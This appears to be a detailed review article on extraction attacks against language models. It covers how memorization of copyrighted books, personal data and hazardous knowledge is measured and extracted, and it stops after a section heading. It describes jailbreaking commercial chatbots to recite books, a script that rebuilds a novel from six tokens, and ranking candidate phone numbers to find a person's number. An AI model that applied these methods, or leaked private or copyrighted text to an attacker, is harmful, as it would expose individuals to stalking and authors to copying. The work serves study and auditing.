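# Extraction attacks on language models: copyrighted text, personal data and hazardous knowledge

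## One kind of attack, three kinds of protected content

An extraction attack is a deliberate attempt to make a language model output something it learned in training that its developer doesn't want it to reveal. Attackers target copyrighted works such as novels and newspaper articles, personal data such as phone numbers, and hazardous knowledge, which is technical knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause mass harm. Early research treated extraction almost entirely as a privacy problem, according to *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). Copyright became a second major concern with lawsuits such as the one the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In computer security, "extraction" can also refer to other kinds of attack. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025)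 also uses the word for copying a model's behaviour and stealing valuable prompts.

### Training, memorization and alignment

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing nodes arranged in layers. Numbers called weights, or parameters, set how strongly each node influences the nodes in the next layer. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A sampling procedure then picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the sequence, and the network runs again. In an example from Cooper and Grimmelmann, a model given "once upon a" might assign a 95 percent probability to "time" and a small probability to "midnight", because Poe's "The Raven" opens with "Once upon a midnight dreary".

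The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in view:

P(y₁ … yₗ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₗ | prompt, y₁ … yₗ₋₁)

The probability that a model produces a passage word for word is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 99 percent, the model produces the full passage in about 60 percent of attempts. At 50 percent per token, it does so about once in a quadrillion attempts. A model that reliably recites a long passage must therefore give nearly every token a probability close to 100 percent.

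Training produces this certainty. A program works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Most of what the model learns this way is general, but the procedure cannot distinguish general patterns from the exact wording of one text. It is a pattern of English that adjectives precede nouns, but it is also a pattern, as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough patterns of the second kind has memorized the book. Models more readily memorize text that recurs many times in the training data, because repetition makes it look like a likelier pattern.

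Estimates of how much a model memorizes depend on the model and the test. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1 percent of its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider such estimates seriously low, because the usual tests count only exact matches and try only simple prompts. Nobody can determine how much a model has memorized by reading its weights, because each training text may change every weight a little and the model has no index of what it has memorized.

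After this first stage, the model is a base model, which only continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further to hold a conversation, follow their usage policies and refuse some requests. The result is called an aligned model. Alignment makes models much less likely to recite training text, and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) notes that aligned chatbots seldom do so under the standard tests. But a chatbot that doesn't recite a novel when asked may still contain most of it. Researchers have recovered training text from aligned models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and with fine-tuning, which is further training on new data.

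The company behind a commercial chatbot also runs the model inside a larger system, which may screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction

Lawyers and engineers have often meant different things when they say a model "contains" a text. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish four terms. A model has *memorized* a particular piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. *Reconstruction* is the recovery of that copy by any means, not only by prompting. *Regurgitation* occurs when the model generates the copy as an output, whatever the user intended. *Extraction* is regurgitation that the user intended to cause.

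Every extraction is thus a regurgitation, and every regurgitation implies memorization, but a model can memorize text that no user ever sees. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with Google Books, which holds complete scans but shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds one page in ten. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found such text in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). The model's probability of generating certain book passages was too high for ordinary predictability to explain, yet so low that no feasible number of attempts would produce them.

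The role of intent in these definitions matters because AI companies have argued that users manipulate prompts to extract text. When the *Times* showed that GPT-4, given the start of an article, could continue it nearly word for word for hundreds of words, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's complaint by saying that one can find any article in a toothpick by measuring the toothpick precisely enough and translating the result into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison because Cowen's measuring instructions supply all the information, whereas ChatGPT produced sentences that were absent from the prompt. They seem to be right, since no prompt can extract what the model never memorized. A user's motives may still affect who is responsible, and courts must also decide whether a model is itself a copy in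 law.

Regurgitation can also happen without an attacker. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months after the two chatbots gave out the engineer's personal number as the number for pharmacies and other businesses. It is unclear whether the number came from training data, and a chatbot can also find a number on the web or make one up that happens to be real.

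The definitions leave out much of what models learn. When a user asked ChatGPT's image generator for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, it produced a recognizable Vader, though no such picture existed for it to copy. The model had combined things it learned from many images. Cooper and Grimmelmann class this as generalization, not memorization. Models often produce hazardous knowledge in the same way, so "extracting" it has to mean getting the model to output content it learned, whether or not any one document contained that content.

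### Five questions about an attacker

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, meaning the attacker's goal and resources. Five questions cover most of what matters for extraction attacks.

Extraction attacks differ first in what the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, any memorized text will do, which suits a researcher who wants to show that a model leaks. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular item, which is harder to extract. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a typical case, in which the attacker has the beginning of a training text, generates many possible continuations and must then identify the real one.

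Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker using an ordinary chat window sees only text. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which help the attacker rank candidate continuations. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which customers can use to weaken its alignment. An attacker with the weights controls everything, including the sampling procedure, and avoids the filters that a company runs around its own chatbot. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that groups extraction attacks by access, cites findings by More and colleagues that an attacker who can query several saved versions of a model has a further advantage.

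An attacker's prior knowledge can matter as much as access to the model. Longer prompts from the original text tend to extract more of it, so an attacker can extract some passages only if they already have much of the document.

The fourth question is how many attempts an attacker has the money and patience to make. If a single attempt yields the target with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 percent, the target will turn up within 300 attempts with a probability of about 95 percent, unless the provider notices the repeated attempts and stops them. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues would call memorized text extractable only if the model is nearly certain to generate it within a realistic query budget. Cooper also treats the cost of an experiment as part of its threat model and criticizes researchers who leave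 it out.

Last comes the test of success, which is where the three kinds of content differ most. The table gives plausible answers for three attackers.

| | A reader after a novel | A stalker after a phone number | A person after dangerous technical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | The text of one book | One current number for one person | Usable knowledge, from any source |
| Access | Usually chat | Usually chat | Chat, or an open-weight model |
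| Already knows | The title and opening lines | A name, perhaps a town or employer | The goal, and anything from very little to a professional training |
| Can spend | Little more than the price of the book | Many hours, little money | From almost nothing to the budget of an organized group |
| Succeeds if | Long stretches match the original | Every digit is right and the person is the right one | The answer is correct and moves the work forward |

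### Where the answers differ

A novel is one long fixed string, which helps the attacker because the opening lines are easy to find and every correct sentence the model produces becomes context for the next. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 through interfaces that returned text without probabilities, starting from little more than a book's first sentence. Their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered 95.8 percent of the book nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak. Claude took 258 attempts to jailbreak, and GPT-4.1 took 5,179 and then refused to continue past the first chapter.

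*Harry Potter* is a favourable case for extraction. Across eleven books still in copyright, most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of the text or less. An ordinary reader would also find it simpler to buy the book, so Cooper treats market substitution, whether an output could replace the original for a buyer, as separate from memorization and extraction. A publisher may care more about market substitution than about the other two.

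An attacker seeking personal data wants a short fact about a person, such as a phone number. This is far shorter than the passages that researchers normally require as proof of extraction, and a nearly correct number is useless or belongs to someone else. A model is less likely to have memorized a private number than a famous novel, because the novel recurs all over the web while the number may appear on a single page. But one successful extraction is enough to harm the person, and a stalker can check the number by calling it. A reporter for Gizmodo (2026) found that ChatGPT gave out the reporter's own address and phone number, both out of date. Such cases are weak evidence of memorization when a chatbot can search the web, but the harm is much the same whether the model memorized the number or found it online.

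Someone who wants dangerous technical help does not need any particular document. Textbooks, articles and forum posts may each hold part of the answer, and a paraphrase works as well as a quotation, or better if it is clearer. Comparing outputs with training text therefore reveals little, and an expert has to judge whether an answer is correct and how much it would help. Attackers also have to judge the answers they get, and novices, who have the most to gain from a model, are the least able to notice its mistakes. Attackers do not always need skill at attacking, because underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill needed for cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A toxicology student and a would-be poisoner may also ask the same question, a problem for developers that hardly arises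 with a copyrighted novel.

### Two families of defence

Developers can try to keep content out of a model's weights or block it at the output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls these aims removal and suppression. Strictly, removal means training a model without the unwanted data. Less demanding methods include unlearning, which alters a finished model, and differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record during training. Suppression includes refusals learned in alignment and filters on prompts and answers. Engineering cannot fully fix the weaknesses of either approach. A developer can delete a specific paper on designing viruses from the training data, but cannot in the same way delete the general idea of how to make a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many sources. Suppression leaves the content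 available to anyone who gets past it, and a filter outside the model offers no protection once the weights are public. Developers therefore combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, which the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. How well each layer works depends on what it has to recognize. A filter can check an answer against the stored text of a novel. It can also detect the format of a phone number, although the format does not show whether the number belongs to a stalker's target or a pharmacy. To catch hazardous knowledge, it has to assess the meaning of the answer.

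## What counts as proof of extraction

When a model outputs a sentence from its training data, it may have memorized the sentence, or the sentence may have been easy to predict. To tell the two apart, most researchers start with prefix prompting. A tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the training data and lets it generate 50 more. The passage counts as extracted if the new tokens match the original exactly. Testers usually use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The same prompt then always produces the same output, so one try is enough. Researchers call this test discoverable extraction.

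Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, estimated that running the test on an entire training set would take one graphics processor over 30 years, so they tested samples. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the passages from a 50-token prefix and 65 percent from a 450-token prefix. A longer prefix narrows down what can come next, which raises the probability of a memorized continuation. But *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that no prefix, however long, will make a model produce whatever continuation the tester chooses. Other text in the prompt may also matter. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) scores each passage with the prefix alone and again with surrounding text, and tracks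 whether the extra text exposes or suppresses the continuation.

Prefix prompting is closer to an audit than to an attack, because the tester already has the document. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate category for text that an attacker can recover without access to the training data.

### Why 50 tokens

The minimum length is meant to exclude coincidental matches. To set it, Nasr and colleagues looked for overlaps between the largest training sets they used and news articles written after those sets were collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50 to be safe. They also excluded monotonous output such as lists of numbers, which a model can continue at any length without having memorized anything.

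Fifty tokens are roughly 37 words of English, but they averaged 25 words in the training set that Carlini and colleagues used, which contains code as well as prose. The chance of an accidental match falls quickly with length because each added word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued. The 50-token convention also reflects researchers' preference for missing some memorized text over wrongly claiming memorization. Cooper cites the convention in a dispute over fine-tuning experiments that counted matches of only five words.

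### From one try to many

Greedy decoding can miss text that a model would often produce in ordinary use, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a continuation. At the 37th, the correct token was only the second most probable, so the model chose another and never returned to the original text. With random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the same model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the entire continuation.

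Their version of the test replaces the yes or no with that probability. Call it *q*. A tester with access to the token probabilities doesn't have to generate anything to find it. It is enough to run the model once over the original passage, read off the probability of each correct token and multiply. Solving the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, then gives the number of tries *n* needed for at least one success with probability *p*:

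n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For a 90 percent chance of success, the Pythia passage needs 14 tries. A passage with *q* = 0.01 needs about 230, and one with *q* of one in a million needs about 2.3 million. The calculation assumes that the prompt and the sampling settings stay the same. It also works for models that don't write from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in tokens over a series of steps, multiplying the probability of each correct token at the step where it appears.

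Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence in the training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of them from Pythia 2.8B, whereas repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04 percent. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. But the greedy figure can also overstate how much users would extract in practice. To extract as many passages from Pythia 2.8B as greedy decoding did, with 99.9 percent probability, a user would need more than 169 tries per passage. The test used can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling.

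With enough tries, though, a model may also produce text that it never memorized. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the same test on a negative control, 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that the model cannot have memorized. Given 500,000 tries, Pythia 2.8B would have at least a 90 percent chance of producing the correct continuation for 0.3 percent of these emails, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron ones. Most of the Enron matches therefore can't be luck. The 9.04 percent ceiling calls for more caution because it sets no limit on the number of tries.

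They do not fix the number of tries, *n*, that makes a passage "extractable", because a leak rate that is harmless for stock phrases may be intolerable for personal data. A provider could base *n* on how many queries it expects an attacker to be able to make, and enforce it by limiting queries.

### Matches that are nearly exact

A test that counts only exact matches misses a copy that differs from the original in the spacing around a dash. That difference would matter little to the novelist whose book was copied, so the test understates the leak. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count a continuation as near-verbatim if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens turns it into the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.31 percent chance of producing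 the exact text, but at least a 71.6 percent chance of producing text within five edits of it.

The second figure is hard to calculate because the tester has to add up the probabilities of all acceptable variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace two tokens out of 50. Sampling avoids the enumeration but takes too much computation. If the total probability is 0.001, a reliable estimate for a single passage takes about 100,000 samples.

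Constrained beam search takes much less computation, about as much as generating 20 samples. At each step, the program extends each of its 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step, it takes all 800 extensions, discards those more than five edits from the original, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The sum can be too low, because the search may have dropped some acceptable variants, but it can't be too high.

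This works because memorized text stays close to the model's most likely tokens. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of even 0.001, its tokens must average about 87 percent each, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's first choice. Beam search looks among these high-probability continuations. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, greedy decoding with exact matching extracted 0.61 percent. Beam search raised this to 1.42 percent for exact matches and 2.57 percent for near-verbatim ones, while the rates on newer Wikipedia text stayed close to zero. Some passages of *Gatsby* had no chance of being reproduced exactly, because one correct token was outside the 40 that the sampler could choose from, but a near-verbatim copy was likely.

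Counting text with small edits as extracted makes sense for books but not for phone numbers, and the test can't be applied to answers on hazardous subjects because there is no original text to compare them with.

### The matched comparison

In the negative controls described so far, researchers only checked informally that the rate on unseen text was low. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper et al., July 2026) uses the controls to set a threshold, so that a high probability counts as evidence of memorization only if it is higher than comparable unseen text would get.

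The tester first fixes the model, the way of choosing prompts, the sampling settings and the score, which is usually *q*. The next step is to collect *N* controls. They should come from the same kind of source as the passage under test, with the same length and format, and the model must not have trained on them or on near-copies of them. The tester scores the controls and the passage in the same way and calculates a conformal p-value:

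p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

Suppose a tester has 99 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Five percent of 100 (the controls plus the passage being tested) is five, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If the five highest control scores are 0.02, 0.008, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0006, the results for three test passages might be as follows.

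| Score of the passage | Controls at or above it | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 | Memorized |
| 0.0007 | 4 | 0.05 | Memorized |
| 0.0006 | 5 | 0.06 | No claim |

The last passage fails because it only ties with the fifth control, and a passage has to beat the threshold.

If the passage were unseen text like the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top five no more than 5 percent of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, but only if the controls are comparable to the passage. The test also needs enough controls. With 99, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01, so a tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent needs at least 999.

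A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, since another prompt might bring it out. Success supports the conclusions that the passage, or a near-copy, was in the training data and that the model memorized it. The first conclusion matters when a company keeps its training data secret. The guarantee against false alarms applies to one passage at a time, so someone who tested 5,000 unseen passages at the 5 percent level should expect about 250 false alarms. To keep the risk of even one false alarm among them down to 0.1 percent, a standard correction would require about five million controls.

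Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the end of the training data in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. With greedy decoding, the model completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54 percent of the training passages. It did the same for 1.84 percent of the controls, which is the false-positive floor. Without the controls, the entire 7.54 percent would have looked like memorization. The convention of requiring 50 matching tokens held up well here. At that length the rate was 0.74 percent and the floor 0.04 percent, and even that floor came from a single control, which turned out to contain older text.

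Short matches are more common than long ones but are weaker evidence of memorization. When Cooper and colleagues used probabilities instead of greedy decoding and allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token continuation needed one above about nine in a million. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06 percent of the passages counted as memorized on the 10-token test and 2.64 percent on the 50-token test.

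Clean controls are hard to find because new pages often reuse old text. A careful search found 12 contaminated passages among the 5,000 controls. At the strictest setting, removing them raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent. Such contamination makes the test miss memorized passages. If the controls are poorly matched and harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold ends up too low and the test accepts false claims.

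In 2025 Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, and separately John Morris and colleagues, argued that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization because models can complete text word for word that wasn't in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen text was contaminated, since neither group removed near-copies of training text, and it included passages of the US Constitution. That is a good answer for famous texts, which exist in many versions. It doesn't prove that models never complete unseen text, but a matched comparison allows for that possibility because such completions would also appear among the controls and raise the threshold.

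### Memorized but out of reach

For a single book, Cooper and colleagues use a simpler comparison. They pair a book from the training data of Llama 3.1 with a later book by the same author, for example *The Hunger Games* (2008) with *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), and score every overlapping 50-token stretch of both. After removing passages that the later book quotes from older sources, they take its highest score, round it up to the next power of ten, and use the result as the threshold for the earlier book. This procedure has no certified false-positive rate, because neighbouring stretches share most of their words and so don't count as separate controls. It also depends heavily on the two books being a fair match. It doesn't find memorization everywhere, though. In Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one stretch passed the threshold.

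For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹ for *The Da Vinci Code* to 10⁻²⁷ for *The Hunger Games*. Probabilities this small can still count as proof. A probability of 10⁻²⁷ over 50 tokens is about 29 percent per token, and no passage from the later book by the same author exceeded it. A passage whose tokens average 50 percent has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, a trillion times higher, and ordinary predictability is a poor explanation for a gap that large.

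However, nobody could extract such a passage by sampling. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the text at least once. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call memorized text extractable only if it can be extracted within a realistic query budget. For their illustrative budget of 100,000 tries, *q* must be at least about three in 100,000. By that standard, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, although 68.5 percent of it passed the test for memorization.

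The computation needed to extract a text depends on the method as well as the text. With about as much computation as 20 samples, beam search recovered passages of the novel, totaling 1.8 percent of the book, that random sampling would not have reached in 100,000 tries. Beam search needs token probabilities, so someone with access only to a chat window can't use it. Picking the right version out of 800 candidates also requires having the book, although the top candidates alone recovered 6.1 percent of the text.

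### Prompts that contain the answer

The clearest false positive occurs when a prompt contains a sentence from the training data and asks a chatbot to repeat it. The output matches the training data perfectly, but it is not evidence that the model memorized the sentence. The sentence still counts as extractable under the definition that Nasr and colleagues use, which requires only that an attacker can construct any prompt that produces the text. The first study of extraction from language models, in 2021, dealt with this problem by using only short prompts.

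A matched comparison tests a model on text from its training data and on similar text that it was not trained on. Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 openings of Wikipedia entries from its training data and, as controls, 3,000 from later entries. It reproduced 70.1 percent of the first group exactly and 70.6 percent of the second. Because the model did just as well on the controls, the test gives no grounds for claiming memorization. Counting from 1 to 100 or repeating "I love you" gives no grounds either, since a model will continue these sequences whether or not it has memorized a particular example.

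### Famous quotations

Short quotations are harder to judge, because the model has very probably memorized them but a given test may not show it. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that produces it. One of their examples is the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that elicits this 17-token sentence from Llama 2 13B. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

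The comparison has its own weaknesses. The published code often reported success for prompts that didn't produce the quotation, so Cooper and colleagues replaced its criterion with a looser one, an average probability of at least 90 percent per token. Unlike the Gretzky prompt, the Brunson prompt also contained several words of the quotation. One success on unseen text shows that the method can produce false positives, but not how often it does.

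A better control would be to run the same search on a large set of recent quotations of the same length and style, and to penalize prompts that reuse words from the answer. Sometimes no close match exists. For a Sherlock Holmes story, there is no recent writing by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other mysteries that the model hasn't trained on and say that the comparison is looser. Carlini and colleagues instead tested the same passages on a different model. GPT-2, which had trained on different data, completed about 6 percent of them, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. This method doesn't help with a famous line, since almost any model will have trained on it.

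### Phone numbers

A phone number is always shorter than the 50 tokens the usual convention requires, so a model that recited someone's private number on request would not count as having leaked anything. Hayes and colleagues did use phone numbers from the training data as targets, prompting the model with the text before each number, and found that numbers repeated more often were easier to extract. However, their negative control consisted of emails.

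The length rule is a stand-in for unpredictability, and digits are much less predictable than words. A model trained on English can often predict the next ten tokens of an encyclopedia entry without having memorized it, but its odds of guessing ten random digits are one in ten billion. The digits of a phone number aren't all random, though. In the United States, a person's town may reveal the area code and perhaps the next three digits, so the test is whether the model can produce the last four.

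That suggests using the other possible endings as controls. The tester can keep the prompt and the first six digits fixed and score all 10,000 endings, with the 9,999 false ones as controls. If the real ending ranks first, the p-value is one in 10,000, a far stronger result than 99 controls could give. Carlini and others did something similar in 2019, as Hayes and colleagues describe, by planting random secrets in training data and ranking each one against other possible secrets.

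Businesses often choose numbers with endings such as 0000 or 1234, which a model may favour even if it hasn't memorized the number, so the tester should compare a memorable number with other memorable ones. Some decoys will be other people's numbers, which the model may also have memorized, and this makes the test stricter. The prompt must not contain the number in any form. The tester should also repeat the test with other names in the prompt. If the model gives the same number for everyone, it has memorized the number but not whose it is. With a chatbot, the tester has to switch off web search first and, if token probabilities aren't available, estimate the ranking from many repeated answers.

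The ranking also shows how many guesses an attacker would need. Suppose the real ending of a text is a phone number, and it ranks 40th out of 10,000 candidates. The p-value is 0.004, which is too high for a tester who accepts only 0.1 percent false positives, but a stalker who called the numbers in ranked order would reach the right person on the 40th call.

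## Prefix prompting in open models

The first large extraction study attacked GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from the model, some with no prompt and others prompted with short snippets of web text. They then looked for samples to which GPT-2 assigned a suspiciously high probability, for example one much higher than a smaller model assigned to the same text. Of the 1,800 samples they checked, 604 were memorized. Forty-six contained people's names, not counting news articles, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One output gave a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address. Some of the recovered strings had appeared in only one training document.

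A search like this proves that a model leaks training data, but it doesn't measure how much the model has memorized. To measure that, Carlini, Lee and colleagues worked from passages in the training data in their follow-up study. They tested models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Extraction rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the length of the prefix. Each effect was roughly logarithmic, so a model ten times as large completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. The effect of repeated copies is one reason developers now remove duplicates before training.

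Later researchers still prompted models with a prefix, but they reported a probability instead of a yes-or-no result. They also began to study how much of a particular work a model had memorized, which can't be determined from an average over a whole training set.

### Two hundred books, fourteen models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, A. Feder Cooper, Mark Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They drew half of the titles at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta. Pythia 12B and nine of Meta's Llama models had certainly trained on Books3. Three other models came from companies that don't disclose their training data. The last, Microsoft's Phi 4, had trained mostly on synthetic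 text and not on whole copyrighted books.

Their program works through a book with a sliding window. It takes 100 tokens from the start, uses the first 50 as the prompt and computes the probability that the model continues with exactly the other 50. It then moves ten characters forward and repeats the test, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. The windows overlap heavily because testers rarely know where the training program cut the book into pieces, and a passage may be easier to recover from one starting point than from another. A continuation counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 percent. The book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

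The threshold is strict. In a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed it. The most likely of the other continuations had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

Coverage varied enormously, as these six books show.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
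| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% | 1.7% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.9% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1% | 1.6% | 76.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

For most of the 200 books, only a small percentage of the text could be extracted, as with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. These percentages exaggerate how much of the prose a model has memorized, because the extracted text often comes from copyright notices, publishers' addresses and author biographies that appear in many other places. Phi 4 could also complete Bible verses and lines from a Barack Obama speech that one of the books quotes. A result below about 1 percent is therefore weak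 evidence that a model was trained on the book.

The books with high coverage are mostly famous ones, which fits the earlier finding about repeated copies. But fame doesn't explain the differences between models. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are similar in size, come from the same company and were both trained on Books3, yet coverage of *Ulysses* is nearly fifty times higher in the newer model. Better overall prediction doesn't explain the differences either, since Qwen 2.5 72B predicts text better on average than Llama 3.1 70B but has memorized much less of these books. Cooper and colleagues don't know what Meta changed, and they doubt that a few extra copies of each book would be enough to explain the increase.

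Coverage also depends on prefix length. Lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent. The figures in the table are therefore lower bounds. For several books, however, coverage levelled off well short of 100 percent as prefixes grew longer.

### Why the average misleads

Cooper and colleagues also ran the usual kind of test, on 40,000 passages drawn at random from 4,000 books in the collection. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest extraction rate of any model they tested this way, at only about 0.6 percent. AI companies have used such figures in court to describe memorization as a rare bug.

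The figure is correct, but a model with a low average can still have memorized entire books. If it had memorized one book in every 200 from cover to cover and nothing from the rest, a random sample would give a rate of 0.5 percent. The average shows how much of the collection a model has memorized, while a copyright claim concerns one work. Most authors would still find little evidence for a claim, because their books would show almost nothing on this test. Memorization can also be uneven within a single book. Coverage of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, was 14 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, but much of that came from one heavily memorized essay.

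The 200 titles cannot show how many books in Books3 a model has memorized, because they are only about 0.1 percent of the collection and half of them weren't chosen at random.

### A whole novel from six tokens

High coverage doesn't guarantee that a model can write out a book, because every window begins with 50 tokens of the book's actual text. Someone using the sliding window to reconstruct a novel would already need about half of its text. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B by supplying only the book's opening.

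The initial prompt was the six-token string "Mr. and Mrs. D". A script of about 100 lines had the model generate 50 tokens at a time by beam search, keeping the eight most probable versions at each step, and added the best version to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the script dropped the oldest text as it added new text, so from then on the prompt contained only the model's own output.

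The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters. When it did, the script deleted the stop marker and inserted the next chapter heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE". The model received no other outside help, and the headings revealed nothing about the story. Getting the procedure to work took nine attempts, three of them for setup and debugging.

The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison in which 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and British or American spelling, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. One apparent invention, a remark by Hagrid about returning Sirius's motorbike, was the wording of editions printed before 2004, and the researchers were checking against a different edition.

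The experiment shows that such a copy is possible, but *Harry Potter* is close to the best case for it. The same script produced about 10,000 words of Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations" almost verbatim, roughly the first two-thirds, when given its first sentence. It produced no recognizable text from *Sandman Slim* when given the book's first paragraph. The procedure is also sensitive to its settings, and the output drifted away from *Harry Potter* when the script generated too many tokens at a time.

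### Text around the prefix

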